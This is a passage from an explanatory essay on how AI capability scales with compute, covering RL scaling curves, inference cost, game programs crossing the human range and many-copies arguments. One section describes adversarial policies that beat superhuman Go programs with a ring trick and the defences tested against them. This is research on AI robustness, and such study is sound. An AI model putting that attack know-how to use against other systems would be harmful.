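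That share followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches however long training lasts. (A and B here are unrelated to the A and B in the pretraining formula.) C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. In one comparison B was about 2, which means that a model has made 10% of its gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. Most of the improvement happens within a single tenfold increase in compute, and further training on the same problems adds almost nothing.

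The curves predicted later results well. In the longest run, the formula was fitted to the first 50,000 hours and closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. The estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02 between repeated runs.

A ceiling in an RL curve is specific to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems, so it need not be the plateau that sceptics expect. The best recipe that Khatri and colleagues found had a ceiling of 61%, and several recipes from other developers levelled off lower. In an earlier version of the recipe, doing one calculation in the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Extending the model's reasoning limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth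 of the RL compute. A developer who reaches a plateau therefore has several known ways to raise it. Nobody has yet fitted a law for how the ceiling rises with model size or with the supply of problems, which would matter most for the engineer question.

The plateau comes partly from how the algorithm learns. It compares sixteen attempts at each problem, so it learns nothing from a problem that the model solves every time or never. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. Training an AI engineer with RL therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the system can do sometimes but not reliably. Such tasks get harder to write as the system improves, and if it passed the best human engineer, somebody would also need a sound way to grade its work.

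Newer work has questioned the S-curve, or at least its practical importance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most developers can afford. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute, R = R₀ + B log(C/C_ref), fits about as well as the S-curve, and both formulas account for over 99% of the variation on average. Only the S-curve has a ceiling, so data from the affordable range cannot show where that ceiling is. Extrapolation was highly reliable in mathematics, but only up to twice the compute, and it was noisier in coding and planning. Forecasts over one doubling are useful for running a laboratory, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

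### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A rising success rate could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL does only the second, what it can achieve depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so a limit on imitation would also limit RL.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing RL-trained models with their base models, the same models before RL. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the results include problems a model can solve only rarely. For example, a model that gets a problem right on 2% of attempts will almost always fail on the first try, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 tries.

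The RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

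A model given hundreds of attempts could guess a correct answer in mathematics, but hardly in programming, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests. For some of the hardest mathematics problems, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers and usually found at least one sound solution among the base model's attempts. They also found, in a check of only two problems, that the base model would have been likely to produce the RL-trained model's answers. Only distillation, in which a small model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, widened the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation is little help at the top of the human range, where no stronger teacher is available.

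The strongest doubt about these results is whether the models had received enough RL. Yue and colleagues studied small open models after fairly short training, and they explicitly left open whether more RL would carry a model past its base. Khatri and colleagues describe an experiment called ProRL, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters went through about 2,000 steps of RL on a mix of reasoning tasks. Its developers reported new solution strategies beyond the base model's capabilities. Khatri and colleagues' own run was 3.5 times longer, but they measured the average success rate and not the range of solvable problems, so it doesn't show whether RL extends that range. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argued that RL can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence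 of tasks.

There is a plausible mechanism for that view. RL needs an occasional success to build on, so it cannot directly teach a task at which the model always fails. But it can teach an easier task, and once the model does that reliably, it may sometimes succeed at a harder one. Go programs learned this way, because their opponent improved along with them and every game stayed winnable. Whether a sequence of programming or research tasks can produce the same kind of progress has to be tested, and experiments with a fixed set of problems don't test it.

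Yue and colleagues' finding may also matter less for the engineer than it seems to. Suppose a project takes fifty steps in a row and an error at any of them ruins it. An engineer who gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of such projects, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 60%. If RL only turned the first engineer into the second, it would add no new ability at any single step, but it would make the engineer far better at completing long projects. It still would not supply an idea that the base model never has.

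By October 2026, AI systems had advanced far beyond the small models in these experiments. Genewein and colleagues mention one that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Such results make it hard to argue that the whole training recipe is limited to school-level problems. They do not show that RL was responsible, because the base models have also grown.

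### Longer reasoning and the price of equal gains

Developers can also let a trained model reason for longer without changing the model itself. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students in the United States. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute, and in both the points lay close to a straight line.

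Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that the horizontal axes of that chart are logarithmic. A straight line there means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If gaining ten points takes ten times the compute, gaining twenty takes a hundred times and gaining thirty takes a thousand times. In computer science, needing exponentially more compute for steady gains is usually a sign that a method is little better than trying every possibility.

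Ord makes the same complaint about pretraining. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Ord thinks algorithmic progress does not change this relationship, because it only reduces the starting amount of compute, by a factor of about three each year.

Ord's figure of a million times the compute is correct for halving the total error, but it makes scaling look less promising than it is. Much of the total is irreducible, so it would be odd to count that part against the method. With the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but developers have made larger ones. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of their predecessors.

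Later in 2025, Ord compared the two panels of the o1 chart. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but each appeared to cover about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, longer reasoning raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for RL was thus about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more RL. A chart for OpenAI's next model, o3, seemed to show a similar slope for RL, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

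Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost in proportion to RL. Ord thought that the leading developers were close to using equal amounts for RL and pretraining in late 2025. If post-training now often matches or exceeds pretraining, as Genewein and colleagues report, a tenfold increase in RL no longer adds only a small amount to the total.

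Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but a customer pays for longer reasoning at every use, so an AI engineer that thinks a hundred times longer about each design costs a hundred times more per design. Longer reasoning is also more like giving a person more time than making them cleverer. If Ord is right, known techniques would take a system past the best engineers mainly on problems where long thought helps, and only when someone is willing to pay for it.

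One weakness of the argument is that its central ratio comes from a few charts by one company, covering one type of competition problem. Khatri and colleagues also found that recipes differ in both efficiency and ceiling, so other recipes need not share o1's slope. Their own curve was much steeper in the middle. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes only four times the compute. The comparison is loose because their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, but it is a reason not to treat "10,000 times" as a law.

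RL and longer reasoning also don't compete in the way the ratio suggests. A base model gains little from a longer answer until RL has taught it to check its work and try another approach. Ord acknowledges this, and attributes most of the improvement from the first round of RL to reasoning that was about thirty times longer. But then part of the gain from inference compute is a result of RL. Khatri and colleagues found that longer reasoning raises the RL ceiling, which suggests that the two work best together.

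Another reply is that the logarithmic axis is the natural one. A percentage score has to flatten as it approaches 100%, and people who write benchmarks vary the difficulty of the problems so that models won't solve them all at once. The slope of the line therefore depends partly on the test, and problems of nearly equal difficulty would have given a much steeper line for the same model. Effective compute has also been growing about tenfold a year, so steady gains per tenfold increase have meant steady gains per year. Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive, and that a model's practical value may grow much faster than its score. His argument is therefore mainly about cost. It is no reason to expect gains to stop at any particular level of skill, but it does imply that they will slow down when compute can no longer grow so fast.

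A model's value can also lag behind its score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. Ord sees the model as a sign that larger pretraining runs were bringing less improvement than before. Others reply that it used perhaps ten or fifteen times the compute of GPT-4, a much smaller increase than between earlier generations, and so should have improved less. This one case fits both readings, and a decision to discontinue a model also depends on what it costs to run.

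### Error, ability and sudden jumps

The pretraining curves average the error over every token, but some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose a model writes a program of 1,000 tokens in which one token decides whether a loop stops in time, and the model assigns the right choice a probability of one half. If it becomes certain of the right choice, its average error falls by only 0.0007, far too little to notice on a scaling curve. But the program goes from failing half the time to working every time. A model might also lower its average error by a hundred times as much by learning to predict licence notices and standard headings, and be no better at programming.

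A language model's error can fall smoothly with scale while its abilities change abruptly. As researchers tested larger models, they found tasks on which small models scored near zero and models above a certain size did well. They called such abilities emergent. If abilities do appear without warning, a successor to a human-level AI engineer might gain some that nobody had predicted.

The objection is that the jump may come from how the task is scored. If a ten-step task earns credit only when every step is right, then raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99% raises its score from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The score seems to leap while the underlying skill improves gradually. A measure that gives partial credit would have shown the improvement from the start. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found a related problem with a game-playing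 agent, a much simpler system than a language model. The agent's average score per game did not change smoothly with training compute. When the researchers converted its performance into an Elo rating, the rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and they could extrapolate it over up to a hundredfold increase in compute.

This explains many jumps, but they still matter. A customer who needs a working program gets no benefit from nine correct steps out of ten, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for that customer. The objection does show that measuring the individual steps may make the jump predictable. It doesn't rule out that a network sometimes acquires a skill abruptly, so researchers have to check each case with a finer measure.

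### Where human level would be on the curve

Neither formula includes a measure of human performance. The floor of the pretraining curve, E, is the unpredictability of text. A model that reached it would predict what people write as well as possible, which does not correspond to average or outstanding skill at writing. Researchers could measure how well people guess the next token and mark the result on the curve, but this would only show how good people are at guessing tokens, which is not the work engineers do. The ceiling of an RL curve is a success rate on a particular set of problems. It can be lower than a good student's success rate or higher than any mathematician's, depending on which problems the researchers chose.

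The curves therefore give no reason to expect progress either to stop or to leap at human level. The training algorithm reduces error on text in the same way whether or not the system has matched the median engineer, and the next tenfold increase in compute should remove about another third of the reducible error, as the previous one did.

A smooth curve also cannot rule out a slowdown in ability near that point. People wrote almost all of the text on which researchers measure the error, and most of it came from people who are not the best in their fields. A model could keep getting better at predicting this text while learning less and less that would help it do work no person has done. Its error would follow the same curve whether or not this was happening. To find out, researchers need tasks on which both people and machines have been scored and performance can go far past the best human.

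## Games: how scaling carried programs past the best players

Unlike the language-model curves, Elo ratings in games put people and programs on the same scale, which continues well past the best person. A player rated d points above an opponent should score a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points available in their games, which is 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. In several games, programs' ratings have risen from beginner level to far above the world champion's.

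### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which began its training with human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and used no human games. Its training is a loop with three parts.

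The first part is a neural network that takes in the board and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the chance that the player whose turn it is will win. Simply playing the most probable move is fast but unreliable.

The second part is a search that improves on the network's initial move probabilities. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every position along a line, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions that the move has led to. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's initial probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high initial probability and shifts towards those with high average evaluations. The shares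 of visits that the moves receive form a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's own set, p.

In the third part, the program plays whole games against itself in this way, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game, so the first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. The network learns to give the answer that previously took 1,600 explorations to find, without searching. The next search starts from this better guess and finds even better moves, which become the next training target. A new version replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

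The table shows how the program's play developed.

| Training time | Standard of play |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Greedy captures, much like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Grasp of the fundamentals, such as which groups of stones can survive |
| 24 hours | Better than the same kind of network trained on expert human games |
| 36 hours | Better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol (rated 3,739) |
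| 72 hours | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| 40 days, with a larger network | Rated 5,185 |

The program's final rating depended heavily on search. It scored 5,185 with five seconds per move, but its network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. The network without search therefore played about as well as a professional, and a few seconds of search per move made the program stronger than any human player.

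*truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's rating more than 1,500 points above the best human's. At that gap, the human would expect to win about one game in 5,600, so nobody could check the figure by playing a match. It comes from a chain of games between programs that starts from a few games against humans. Lee Sedol's one win in five games against AlphaGo Lee would put his rating about 240 points below the program's, near 3,500, but five games is a tiny sample.

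This superiority was partly in quality, as well as speed. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later it more often played variations that they had not known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns, only much later in its training.

A more general version, AlphaZero, used one design for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. Against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), so its advantage lay in judging positions better.

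AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee came from changes in method as well as scale. In a separate comparison, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo's rating, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the change of algorithm for most of the gain in power and efficiency. The evidence about scaling comes from a single training run, where the method stayed the same and only the amount of practice grew.

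### What a tenfold increase buys in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the effect of compute directly. He used Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because changing the board's size changes the game's difficulty. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them in about 700 million games. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones set the rating for perfect play at zero and measured how far below it each network fell.

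Each network improved along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off. But the best result from any network at a given level of compute rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reached perfect play. On every board size, it rose by 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Adding one row and one column to the board widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo points and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

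In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that such a player would win exactly two-thirds of the time in a very simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. More compute in Hex might therefore work like a larger stock of strategies to pick from. The match is not exact, since the random-number game would give 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 500, and Jones himself says it may be a coincidence.

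He also varied how much the networks searched during play. With ten times more training compute, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. Search only has to solve the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. A developer can reach the same level of play through more training or more search, much as language models can be improved through more training or longer reasoning.

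Jones rated no human players, but they must fall somewhere between random and perfect play, and he found no sudden jumps or stalls anywhere in that range. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, where strength rose with both compute and network size. All of these games are small and simple, though, and Jones cautioned that smooth progress might be specific to Hex.

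### Doubling a chess engine's computation

Chess engines have a longer record, and their gains from each doubling of speed or thinking time do shrink. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass recalls that doubling an engine's speed used to add something like 70 Elo points, and claims that today's top engines gain almost nothing. Tests of individual engines show the decline beginning early. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Andreas Strangmüller ran matches in 2016 with the engine Komodo 9.3, repeatedly doubling the thinking time and playing 3,000 games at each step. A forum thread from the same week, *Doubling of time control*, lists gains of 144 points for the first doubling and 133 for the second.

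Contributors to *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* argue that part of the decline comes from how Elo handles draws. Suppose two strong engines draw 90 of 100 games, and the faster engine wins nine of the other ten. Its score is 54%, which corresponds to a lead of only 28 Elo points. Without the draws, its score is 90%, which corresponds to 382 points. One contributor measured the gain per doubling with and without draws, and found that it fell much less as play improved when draws were left out.

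If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most players believe, strong engines draw because few of their mistakes are serious enough to lose. More computation cannot win a game against an opponent that makes no such mistakes. The shrinking gains would then reflect how little room for improvement is left in chess, just as perfect play leaves none in draughts. They would be weak evidence about tasks with more room.

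### How long programs took to cross the human range

AI Impacts collected histories of how long programs took to go from beginner's play to beating the best people. They cover chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), draughts, or checkers (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, by the project's lead researcher, Katja Grace, 2020), and the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020).

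| Game | Beginner to top human level | Years taken | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | About 49 | Another 656 Elo points by 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 to 2017 | More than 30 | By October 2017, a new version beat the May champion version 89–11 |
| English draughts | About 1956 to 1994 | About 38 | Perfect play by 2007 |
| StarCraft | 1998 to 2018 | About 21 | No measurement given |

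Some of these dates are uncertain. The chess figure for 1957 comes from a book that gives no source, and Go programs of the 1980s had no official ratings because they did not play in tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts says programs passed the best humans in 2006, when an engine's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. The StarCraft date is the weakest. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit, which shows that it played at a high professional level but not that it was better than every human. The result also depends on how fast the program was allowed to give commands, so part of its strength could have been speed.

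The chess record is the most direct evidence on whether progress slows near human level. Engines gained an average of 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, as their rating rose from about 800 to 2902, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. If the early figure is roughly right, progress neither stalled nor sharply accelerated at the level of the world champion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the yearly ratings equal to ten or more years of normal progress.

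The same numbers give a rough analogue of the engineer question. AI Impacts quotes 2200 as professional level in chess, and the highest human rating is 2882, which is 682 points higher. By July 2020 the best engine was rated 3558, another 676 points up, so engines had gone about as far beyond the best player in history as that player was beyond an ordinary professional. The comparison is loose because engines mostly play other engines, and Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

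### Years of research and amounts of compute

The crossing took 49 years but may not have required 49 years' worth of extra compute, because programmers were also improving the software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 189 Elo points of Stockfish's progress over roughly a decade to faster hardware. Two estimates of the total gain were 379 and 631 points, so hardware accounts for 30–50% of it and better algorithms for the rest. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated how well a modern engine would have played on old machines. By that estimate, the better software was worth at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or between 100 and 1,000 times the compute.

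AlphaGo Zero's software stayed fixed during a single training run, in which it played like a beginner after three hours and surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36. If the hardware was the same throughout, it had used twelve times as much training compute by hour 36 as by hour three. Go programs as a whole had needed over thirty years to improve by a similar amount, and researchers spent most of that time finding a method that would scale.

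The techniques in the engineer question would also already exist, so the single training run is the closer comparison. The comparison is still not a forecast, because language models may learn engineering much less efficiently than AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

### The dispute over the width of the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that the gap in intelligence between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, because human brains are so alike. He thinks people wrongly picture the two gaps as about equal. On his view, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might go from average person to Einstein within days.

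Grace's histories appear to contradict this, since programs took decades to improve from the level of poor human players to that of excellent ones. The blogger Scott Alexander had believed Yudkowsky's argument and cited Go as evidence for it. In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he called Grace's case "overall very convincing" and looked for ways to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's.

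Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations keep human abilities spread out. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but you can't tell from the damage how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. So people could differ widely in ability even if their brains have nearly the same design. Alexander objected that this doesn't solve the central puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

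Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*, a game about building with blocks. She could build a calculator out of the blocks, but it would be far slower than the computer itself. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while strong players can use more of the brain's power. He doubted this explanation too, because driving uses abilities that evolution did build, such as recognising objects and moving around them, yet self-driving cars had at the time been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers.

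Alexander also considered that programs might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls within the human range. This is a form of the jaggedness seen in current models. He thought this was certainly part of the truth, but was surprised that the average fell between the worst and best humans so often.

In his last suggestion, Alexander dropped Yudkowsky's premise. If a mouse scores 10 on some scale, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, then people are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among people are large. AI that improved steadily would then take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution produced this large rise quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy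 to make bigger by adding hydrogen. His main evidence was brain size, which he admitted is a very weak measure of intelligence.

Measuring the range in compute instead of years resolves some of the conflict. Chess ratings from beginner to best player span about 2,080 points. At 70 points per doubling, covering that range with faster computers alone would take about 30 doublings, a billionfold increase. AlphaGo Zero needed about twelve times as much training to surpass Lee Sedol as it did to reach beginner level. The chess figure is an overestimate, because each doubling helps a weak engine more, but the two figures differ so much that the compute needed to cross the human range must depend largely on the method. Grace's evidence therefore refutes the idea that every AI will cross the range quickly, but it doesn't show that the next crossing will be slow.

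Games are also an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's claim, because his comparison of brains concerns only how well people can learn, while differences in chess skill also reflect what they have learned. A chess beginner may be a brilliant physicist who learned the rules last week, and much of the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster comes from practice.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

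A program with a high rating can still have a glaring weakness, because a rating measures average play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its choice of move in any position but could not see its parameters. It was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be superhuman.

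The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo's stones to form a large ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to prevent their capture. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attack won 72% of the time. These results violate the assumption behind Elo ratings that players can be put in a single order, because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

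Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was to have KataGo practise from positions that contain such rings, as its developer had begun to do. The defended version never lost to the original adversary, but after a little more training the adversary won 92% of their games. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

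For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attacks, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much compute as KataGo still won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search, again with a ring. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a quite different one, and ring attacks beat that as well. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only ever meets its own style of play may never learn to handle positions that this style avoids.

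The defences made attacks less reliable, particularly when KataGo searched more. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, since nobody can train for months against a frozen copy of a human champion, and a person who lost to the ring trick once would watch for it in the next game. But an amateur can easily understand the ring, and a program far stronger than any human still had not fully learned it from vast practice and targeted training. An AI system might similarly write better code than any human and still leave a security hole that a novice would have noticed, and attackers would look for such holes.

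### What Go has that engineering lacks

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero needed in advance. The most important items are the rules and the scoring. Because the rules determine exactly what position follows each move, the program could look ahead without error. Programs can also play well when some information is hidden, as in poker. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates above-average play in limit hold 'em, one form of poker, to 1997 and an unbeatable program to 2015. But the rules of poker are still exact, and an engineer has no comparable rules for predicting how customers will react to a new design.

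Programs could also practice far more than people can. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its 40-day run, which would take a person playing day and night about 3,300 years at an hour a game. It played against a copy of itself, so the opponent was always evenly matched, and every game ended with an undisputed winner. Engineers can score work just as easily and reliably when a machine can test it, such as making a program faster, but they can't do this for large design decisions.

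## Experiments with copies, speed, tools and teams of agents

Adding search took AlphaGo Zero from professional to superhuman play without changing its network. A developer with a weakly human-level system might hope for a similar gain without further training by running more copies, running them faster and building a better scaffold around them.

### The many-copies argument

Genewein and colleagues argue that human-level copies could together be superintelligent. Their argument applies even if individual models stop improving. As long as effective compute kept growing, developers could run perhaps millions of copies within a few years, and the copies could divide up large problems as people do in companies and markets.

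If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, a developer could run 10 billion copies for every one it can run today, which is more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues also cite a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that started with 1,000 copies would have about 16 million after three years. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. These figures extend recent trends. They would be too high if better systems needed much more compute per copy, or if developers used most of the new compute for research.

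Adding researchers can make up for some loss of productivity. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical pace of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a developer could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking compute from other work. A manager program could also communicate with every worker directly, so a very large group might need few layers of management.

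Human organisations gain from dividing work and from combining people with different knowledge. Copies of one model clearly help with dividing work. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether copies that differ only in their instructions can also complement one another as human specialists do, and whether such groups would be useful for most research and development or only for a fairly narrow set of tasks. Experiments have begun to test these questions, with far fewer than a million copies.

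### Many tries at the same problem

The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Large Language Monkeys* with a programming model on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source software. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts, it solved 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best system limited to one attempt.

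If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 250 tries, this is nearly 100% when p is 10%, 92% when p is 1% and only 22% when p is 0.1%. If p is zero, no number of tries will help. Since a real collection contains problems of all these kinds, the share solved rises slowly. Brown and colleagues found that it often rose in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tries, and that a curve of this form fitted well:

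c(k) = exp(−a × k^(−b))

Here c is the share of problems solved at least once, and a and b are positive constants. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures gives 32% after ten tries, 50% after a hundred and 65% after a thousand. Between ten and a thousand tries, each tenfold increase adds about 16 percentage points.

The extra correct solutions are useful only if someone can identify them. Brown and colleagues say that the gains lead directly to better performance in programming and formal proofs, where a machine can check each answer. Without such a check, a developer could choose the most common answer, but this would miss a correct answer that appears in only 1% of tries. If an AI engineer proposes 250 designs for a payment system, its employer has to review them all to find the best one.

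*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides more recent evidence. It describes a test built from 68 of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the many that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

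Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
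|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Other problems | 0 of 172 | No success |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so Astra probably needed to work for longer rather than try again under the original limit. The failures are less informative, because Epoch AI tried most of the other problems only two to five times. A model that solves a problem on a fifth of its attempts will still fail three times in a row about half the time.

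The test also requires a model to write its proof in Lean, which can make the proof much longer. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model might find a proof but run out of money before writing it in Lean. Even after a proof passes Lean's check, a mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in a report on earlier Astra proofs.

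By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). One OpenAI release of over 700 proofs accounted for many of the 17. Epoch AI had noted in September that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results. Without a count of failed attempts, outsiders can't tell how much of a success came from a better model and how much from more tries.

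### What tools and scaffolds bring out of a model

Epoch AI gave all five models the same scaffold, which let them run programs, use computer algebra, search 476,000 mathematics papers, keep notes and pass work to helper agents. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none, so its lead came from a better model rather than better tools. Two problems is a small lead, but Astra solved both on every attempt.

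Scaffolds can nevertheless reveal abilities that ordinary use does not. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open mathematical problem that two users first got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve. When Epoch AI ran other models on the problem in its own scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 each solved it at least some of the time.
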